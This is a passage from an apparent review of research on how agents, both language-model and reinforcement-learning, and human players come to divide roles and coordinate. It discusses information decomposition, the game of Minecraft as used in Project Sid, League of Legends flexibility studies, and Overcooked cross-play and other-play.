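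Consistent differences between agents, such as one regularly guessing lower than the rest, appeared in more groups when the agents had personas, and in the most groups with the third prompt. The overall success rate didn't differ significantly between the prompts. The differences may last because the persona stays in the prompt, so a cautious character can guess low in every round without having learned to do so. The third prompt comes close to assigning a role, since it instructs each agent to compensate for others that might be guessing higher or lower.

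### Separating complementary behaviour from alignment

Agents can coordinate by behaving alike or by complementing one another. Riedl tried to tell these apart with *information decomposition*. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the idea. Suppose we want to predict an outcome $Y$ from what two agents do, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The information that the agents jointly provide has four parts:

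$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}$$

The *redundant* part is available from either agent alone. Each *unique* part is available from only one of them. The *synergistic* part is available only to someone who observes both.

For example, suppose two agents each enter 6 or 7, aiming for a total of 13. If a single coin toss decides the number they both enter, the total is 12 or 14. We can tell from either agent's number whether the total is too low or too high, so there is 1 bit of redundant information. If each agent tosses a separate coin, they hit the target half the time. Knowing one number then doesn't help us predict whether they succeed, but we can work it out from both, so there is 1 bit of synergy.

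Redundancy thus corresponds to alignment, and synergy to an outcome that depends on the combination of the agents' choices. But agents can show synergy without having roles, as the second pair did by tossing coins. A pair in which one agent always enters 6 and the other always enters 7 has perfect roles and always succeeds, yet its synergy is 0 because the outcome never varies.

Riedl therefore also compared the real data with shuffled versions. One test shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but breaks any link between an agent and its habits. Another shuffled blocks of rounds to disrupt the way agents responded to one another over time. A measure that is higher in the real data than in the shuffled data depends on whatever the shuffling disrupted.

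The main tests showed some synergy with all three prompts, though the evidence was weakest for the third. The guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt, and even then they predicted it no better than those of the most informative pair among the three. Riedl interprets this as agents aligning with the group's overall direction. The instruction to think about others seems to have increased both alignment and individual differences.

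The evidence that the third prompt also produced complementary behaviour depends on the statistical method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, he found synergy only with the third prompt using one correction for shared trends, but only with the other two prompts using another. The measures also require a definition of redundancy, because ordinary information theory supplies three equations for the four unknown parts. Riedl and Rosas note that none of the several proposed definitions is best for every purpose.

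Groups with more of both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither alone predicted which groups succeeded. This fits the game, where agents must all react to the same feedback, but not all by the same amount.

### Feedback that turns two coders into a team

Language-model agents can also acquire roles through training. Mao and Perrault changed their small models' weights until some cleaned the river and others ate apples. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises the agents' written instructions instead of their weights. After several attempts at a task, a language model called the critic reads the full record and writes separate feedback for each agent. Other models combine each agent's feedback and rewrite that agent's instructions.

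In one example, two agents began with the same instructions for solving programming problems. After five rounds of revision, one concentrated on writing the code and the other on reviewing and improving it, although nobody had specified these roles. Separate feedback can make identical agents diverge because a small difference in what they did leads to different advice, which makes them less alike.

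The roles may also have come from the critic, a language model trained on a great deal of text about software teams, where one person writes code and another reviews it. Its advice could have steered the agents towards that convention. Yao and colleagues present the coders as an illustration and don't count how often the same division appeared. Repeating the training would show whether pairs always end up as an implementer and a reviewer.

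LangMARL solved 73.2 per cent of the programming problems, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best alternative. It also earned the highest rewards in five Overcooked kitchens. In one kitchen, the critic advised a cook to put ingredients where its partner needed them. Performance fell when feedback for the whole team replaced separate feedback for each agent. But separate feedback can improve an agent's skill as well as its role, so this comparison doesn't show how much the division of labour contributed.

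### Farmers, guards and villagers

The game Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build things, gives agents much more freedom than a kitchen. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put 30 language-model agents with the same personality into one village for 20 minutes. All had the same goal, to survive and create an efficient village, and had the locations of the farm, minerals, pasture, forest and town hall. Every five to ten seconds, each agent set a new goal based partly on what it believed the others were doing.

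Agents became farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles. When Altera removed the part of the program that let agents form impressions of one another, their roles became more alike and no longer lasted. This suggests that the agents divided the work by taking one another into account, as Goldstone and colleagues argue people do.

GPT-4o gave each agent a role label based on its recent goals. Successive labels were based on overlapping sets of goals, so they would tend to agree even if the agent's behaviour was changing. This overlap can't explain the difference between the two versions of the program, since both used the same method. The labels also matched what agents did. Farmers gathered seeds, guards crafted fences, and fishers made rods and boats.

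The mix of roles depended on each village's goal. Villages told to become martial had scouts and strategists, while artistic ones had curators and collectors. The list of places in the agents' memories may also have suggested some jobs. *Project Sid* doesn't report whether villages with specialised agents produced more than villages without them, so the roles may have been conventions the models knew from human villages.

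In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six belonged to neither. In each round, the agents discussed who should produce which of three goods, divided their own labour among the goods and shared the results. Ji and colleagues report a "lock-in" score, out of a maximum of 1, of 0.972 when all agents started with the same skills and 0.985 when their skills differed. They interpret these scores as stable specialisation.

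The score doesn't support that conclusion. In one of the study's two definitions, it measures how closely an agent's division of labour $\ell_i$ matches its skills $s_i$:

$$\text{lock-in}_i=\frac{\ell_i\cdot s_i}{\|\ell_i\|\,\|s_i\|}$$

Each round, the simulation adds an agent's labour on each good to its skill in that good. If an agent starts with a skill of 2 in each good and always divides its time equally, its skills after 30 rounds are $(12,12,12)$, which match its labour perfectly, and it scores 1. An agent with the same starting skills that spends all its time on one good ends with $(32,2,2)$ and scores 0.996. A village of generalists would therefore score slightly higher than a village of specialists.

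The other definition compares an agent's skills with the goods it likes to consume. A high score then means that villagers are good at making what they themselves want, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to a division of labour.

The high scores also didn't depend on the agents' simulated emotions, moral judgements or social ties. When Ji and colleagues removed these, villages with equal skills scored 0.979, against 0.971 in the full version. They conclude that stable specialisation comes largely from the language model itself. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the villagers' divisions of labour would show whether the villagers specialised at all.

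## How long roles last and what happens when teammates change

A villager who makes the same good for 30 rounds has a lasting role, but perhaps only in that village and with those neighbours. Suppose Ann fetches ingredients while Ben serves. Her role is stable *within a match* if she fetches until the end, and *across matches* if she fetches again in the next match. If Ann and Ben are artificial agents, researchers can retrain both from a new random start. Her role is stable *across training runs* if the agent in her place learns to fetch again. It is stable *across partners* if she still fetches after Cleo replaces Ben.

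A role can be stable in one way and not in another. Rocket League players rotate through their jobs every few seconds. The cleaners in Mao and Perrault's Cleanup team collected no apples at all, so they probably kept to their job throughout. But in Radke and colleagues' experiments, the agent with the same number cleaned the river in one training run and picked apples in another. The language-model agents that chose their own roles in Dochkina's experiments hardly ever kept them from one task to the next.

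### Specialists and generalists in League of Legends

League of Legends players meet new teammates in almost every match, so habits that last must belong to the player, not the team. In *Can You Play Anything Else?*, Chen, Bisberg and Ferrara (2024) measured how much players varied their style. They collected North American matches from mid-June to the end of September 2023, and up to 100 earlier matches per player. Their main analysis covers 3,119 elite players (those in the top three ranks) and 2,304 others, all with at least 100 matches in the most competitive queue.

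Riot assigns every champion one or two of six styles, such as Mage or Tank, which gives 21 possible styles and combinations. If $P_i$ is the share of matches in which a player used style $i$, and $P_{\max}$ is the share of the player's favourite, the flexibility score is

$$F=1-\frac{1}{21}\sum_{i=1}^{21}\left|P_{\max}-P_i\right|$$

The formula is simpler than it looks. No share is larger than $P_{\max}$ and the shares add up to 1, so

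$$F=\frac{22}{21}-P_{\max}$$

The score therefore depends only on how often players use their favourite style. Someone who splits their matches equally between mages and tanks scores 0.55, and so does someone who plays mages half the time and spreads the rest over the 20 other styles.

Elite players were less flexible than other players, and both groups were less flexible in more competitive queues. After adjusting for win rates, the share of matches in which players used their favourite style was about 5 percentage points higher for the elite group. Among players who preferred Fighter-Tanks or Mage-Supports, the elite group included a cluster of extreme specialists, whom players call "one-trick ponies".

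More specialised players also won slightly more often. Those who used their favourite style in 80 per cent of matches had a win rate about 0.4 percentage points higher than those who used it in 40 per cent. Matchmaking gives players stronger opponents as they improve, which hides part of any real advantage. But the data can't show whether specialising helped players win or winning encouraged them to keep the same style.

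To measure change over time, Chen and colleagues calculated the score for every run of ten consecutive matches and fitted a straight line through the results. Elite players became more flexible and the others became slightly less flexible, but the differences are tiny. If the slope is per match, as seems likely, the estimated gap between the groups grows by only 0.01 over 100 matches. The method also misses a complete switch from one style to another. A player who uses only mages for 50 matches and then only tanks for 50 gets the same low score in almost every run of ten, so the line is flat.

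A follow-up, *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026), tracked 4,830 people who played both League of Legends and Teamfight Tactics, a Riot game in which eight people compete individually. Teamfight Tactics offers players random pieces, and those who varied their line-ups tended to win more. In League of Legends, specialists again won more. Yet people who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other. Flexibility in the other game predicted how flexible a player was better than success in the game itself did.

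The researchers conclude that players have lasting preferences for variety or specialisation, which elite players only partly adapt to each game. But the link may be weak. Their best model, which combined all its measures, explained only 22 per cent of the variation in flexibility in League of Legends, though it explained 46 per cent in Teamfight Tactics.

Both studies concern champion styles, not the five positions. A player could use a Fighter-Tank in the top lane one day and in the jungle the next without affecting the score. The studies are good evidence that some players specialise more than others, but not that a particular player stays a jungler. The five positions have lasted much longer than any team of strangers because each new team receives the same labels and most players know what each one involves.

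### The same jobs in different hands

A job can also change hands while the same partners keep playing together. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had people play 20 rounds of Overcooked in a small open kitchen where either cook could do everything. Their partner was a trained agent that didn't learn during the experiment. Over the rounds, the 23 people whose data the researchers kept took over a growing share of the deliveries from the agent, while the number of soups the team delivered hardly changed.

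McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people preferred delivering soup to loading onions. The pay may have contributed, since participants received a bonus for each dish and may have felt that delivering it earned the money. The published counts cover only deliveries, so they don't show whether the agent loaded more onions in exchange.

The researchers also tested 18 pairs of people who stayed together for all 20 rounds. The pairs delivered more soups as the rounds went on. This fits the idea that lasting partnerships help people coordinate, but the players may simply have become better at the game. A comparison group that changed partners every round would separate the two explanations.

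### Why separate training runs disagree

Agents begin training with no preference for delivering soup. When several divisions of labour earn the same reward, small early differences decide who gets which job, as with the two cooks in self-play. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once a pair has settled on one solution, neither agent gains by exploring another alone. The agents therefore get little practice with other solutions.

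Jha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game called Dual Destination. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares, one above them and one below. In one training run, red may learn to go up and blue to go down, while in another they learn the reverse. If we pair red from the first run with blue from the second, both go up. If each solution is equally common, half of all pairs from different runs will clash, even though every agent played perfectly with its original partner.

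The problem is worse in larger teams. Suppose a team has five jobs, and each training run settles at random which player does which. A team with one player from each of five runs is then no more likely to cover every job than five untrained players who pick at random. A newcomer who replaces just one member of an established team has a one in five chance of having learned the missing job.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem of coordinating with a new teammate to a choice between ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Each lever can represent a complete plan for who does what, which works only if both players follow it. A pair trained together soon settles on one lever and then earns 1 every time. Two players from separate training runs match only by chance,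 so they earn 0.1 on average.

If one lever gives a reward of only 0.9, self-play still teaches each pair to use one of the nine levers that give 1. Players from separate runs then choose the same lever one time in nine and average 0.11. They could average 0.9 by all choosing the worse lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, trains an agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable parts of the game have different names. In the lever game, a program shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each player before every training game. An agent can then no longer rely on its partner to choose "lever 4". Formally, other-play looks for

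$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set $\Phi$ of all those that leave the game unchanged.

If both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability $p$, and otherwise choose one of the equal levers, their expected reward under shuffling is

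$$0.9\,p^2+\frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 when $p=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when $p=1$. In Hu and colleagues' tests, all the agents trained with other-play learned to choose the 0.9 lever, and they also chose it with unfamiliar partners.

With other-play, a pair earns 0.1 points less than it could with an agreed convention. The loss is much larger when no lever stands out. With ten equal levers, other-play can't do better than choosing at random, while players who had agreed on a lever in advance would earn 1 every time. Similarly, neither side of the road is better for driving, but everyone has to use the same one. In a team game, other-play may lead agents to give up the best division of labour for a slightly worse arrangement that needs no agreement, such as each cook making whole soups.

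Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them. Self-play agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but averaged 2.52 with partners from other training runs. Other-play raised the average with partners from other runs to 15.32, and the score with training partners stayed almost the same, at 23.93. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. Hanabi players share information more than they divide jobs, so these results concern conventions in general rather than roles.

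Other-play can produce several equally good policies that don't work together, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). For example, two cooks do equally well whether they keep their jobs or swap them every round, and neither plan depends on what the jobs are called. But if one cook follows each plan, they clash in the way Goyal and Janssen described. Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they note that agreeing on an arbitrary rule is what researchers wanted to avoid.

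Other-play also requires the designer to know which parts of a game are interchangeable. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends it with a method that instead learns which changes leave the expected reward the same, including some that go beyond renaming.

### New partners in the kitchen

Testing agents with partners from separate training runs is called *cross-play*. Overcooked is a popular game for these tests because clashes are easy to see. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example of two cooks who each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking. But a low cross-play score doesn't always mean the agents disagreed about their jobs.

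Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents by self-play in each of five standard kitchens and then exchanged their partners. They repeated this with a different kind of training, in which the agents still practised only with themselves but started from many different situations. The program collected these situations by pairing agents from different runs and saving every tenth moment of their games. The average scores were:

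| Kitchen | Usual partner | New partner | New partner, after training with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

A new partner made almost no difference in the first two kitchens but reduced the score by more than half in the last two. In Forced Coordination, as in Mao and Perrault's divided kitchen, the floor plan determines who does what, so partners can't clash over their jobs. The score still fell by almost a third, but training with varied starts removed nearly all of this loss. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents failed mostly because new partners led them into unfamiliar situations, for instance through different timing, and not because their conventions were incompatible.

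The varied starts came from games between the same agents that later played together, so the agents had some indirect experience of their new partners' habits. Part of the loss also remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where cooks can walk around a central obstacle in either direction. In Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, some agents holding an onion in one corner of the ring preferred to go clockwise, while agents from other runs preferred anticlockwise. Two cooks who choose opposite directions can block each other just as two servers can, even though a direction isn't a job.

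Gessler and colleagues also built new kitchens where success depends on agreement. In some, only one cook can see the recipe and has to communicate it to the other. Self-play pairs invented signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. When these agents were given new partners, they often stopped working or kept serving the wrong dish. In the simplest of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 with their usual partner and −55 with a new one. Agents trained with other-play scored 122 and 4, so they did worse with familiar partners and still achieved very little with new ones.

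### Agents that adapt to their partners

Jha and colleagues tried to prevent arbitrary conventions by training each pair in a huge variety of kitchens. A habit such as "red goes up" is useless if the goals keep moving, so agents have to learn rules that depend on the situation. In Dual Destination, their agents came close to the best possible score with new partners, even on a layout they had never seen. When 80 people played Overcooked with several kinds of agent, the agents trained in varied kitchens collided with people least often and received the best ratings for cooperation. But an agent trained with another method, E3T, in the same kitchen used for the test earned more points.

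Training in varied kitchens doesn't always prevent conventions. Zhang and colleagues used a simple foraging game in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals. Agents trained in varied layouts did well with their usual partner but lost much of their reward with a new one. The researchers therefore trained another agent in varied layouts with a group of partners, including copies of them saved early in their training. They also trained it to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. This agent earned about twice as much with new partners in new layouts.

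The same approach worked with people. Seventy-three participants cooked with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. They scored highest with Zhang and colleagues' agent and also rated it the most adaptable. E3T was not among the six, so the two human studies don't show which method is best overall.

In one example, the agent chose where to put an onion based on how well trained its partner was. With a well-trained partner, it usually put the onion into the nearest pot and left the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to carry the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking. This flexibility could make a role less stable across partners while making the team's results more stable.

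Agents still perform worse with people than with other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, partly because people's experience of Overcooked varied. McDonald and Gonzalez's agent also delivered far more soup with a copy of itself than with people.

### Replacing or losing a teammate

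Most tests of replacing a teammate use pairs, where the new partner is half the team. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to as many as five cooks and combined groups of agents that had not trained together. Agents trained with N-XPlay, a method designed for such mixed teams, coordinated better than agents from ordinary self-play, both within their own group and with the other group.

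A newcomer may be able to do every job and still choose the wrong one. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) tested this with artificial assistants in household routines. When an assistant couldn't predict its teammates' actions, the routines took more steps and time, because the assistant could do the same thing as a teammate.

Removing a teammate tests whether the remaining players can do the missing job. In Mao and Perrault's open kitchen, each cook could still deliver soup alone, but in the divided kitchen neither could. The effect of losing a specialist therefore depends on whether anyone else has learned the job and whether the game allows them to do it.

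### Fixed and fluid roles

Keeping the same job gives a player more practice and makes them easier for teammates to predict. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that fixed roles are also simpler to design, but that a system with them may not adapt if an agent fails or the work changes. It gives the example of robot football, where swapping attacking and defending roles can make a team more robust.

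An invented example shows how to weigh these effects. Suppose two specialist cooks make 10 soups per match, while two cooks who have practised both jobs make 9. If one cook is missing and a substitute who can only fetch takes over, the specialists sometimes end up without a server and average 4 soups, while the flexible cook who remains can do whatever the substitute can't, and that team makes 8. If this happens in a share $q$ of matches, specialists do better when

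$$10(1-q)+4q>9(1-q)+8q$$

which means $q<0.2$. Fixed jobs are the better choice here if a cook is missing in fewer than one match in five. A professional team with a stable line-up might meet this condition, but a team of strangers often wouldn't.

A new opponent or a patch can have the same effect as a missing player, because the job a player has practised may suddenly be less useful. When Riot weakened Kayle in January 2026, the practice of players who had specialised in her became less useful, although their teammates and position had not changed. In such cases, trading jobs may not be enough, because the team may need a different set of jobs.

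*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) provides some evidence of this from teams of language-model agents that tried to speed up a demanding program for graphics processors. A team with four fixed roles reached a performance ratio of 0.31, hardly better than the 0.28 of a single agent. A team that could change its roles and way of working reached 0.74. It could, for example, add a Challenger to question claims that no further improvement was possible. This comparison comes from one programming task and doesn't separate the benefit of changing roles from that of having those particular extra roles.

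Rules kept from an earlier task can cause trouble even if the agents are capable of the new one. In an example from *EvoTeam* (2026), a team has a rule from diagnostic work that the file-reading agent should report its findings so that the team can finish. If the team keeps this rule when it next has to write a program, it may stop before any agent has written or tested code.

Players with fixed jobs can also give each other limited help. The instructions for a four-player kitchen in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) assign one player to onions, one to tomatoes, one to slicing, and one to cooking and serving. Players may cover another job only if its holder has been idle for a long time and the work is blocked, and they must return to their own job as soon as there is something to do there. Such rules let players briefly fill in for each other while the four jobs stay the same. With language-model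 agents, this works only if they follow the instructions. Yang and colleagues note that a prompt can include an instruction to repair a failed plan together but can't ensure that agents do so.
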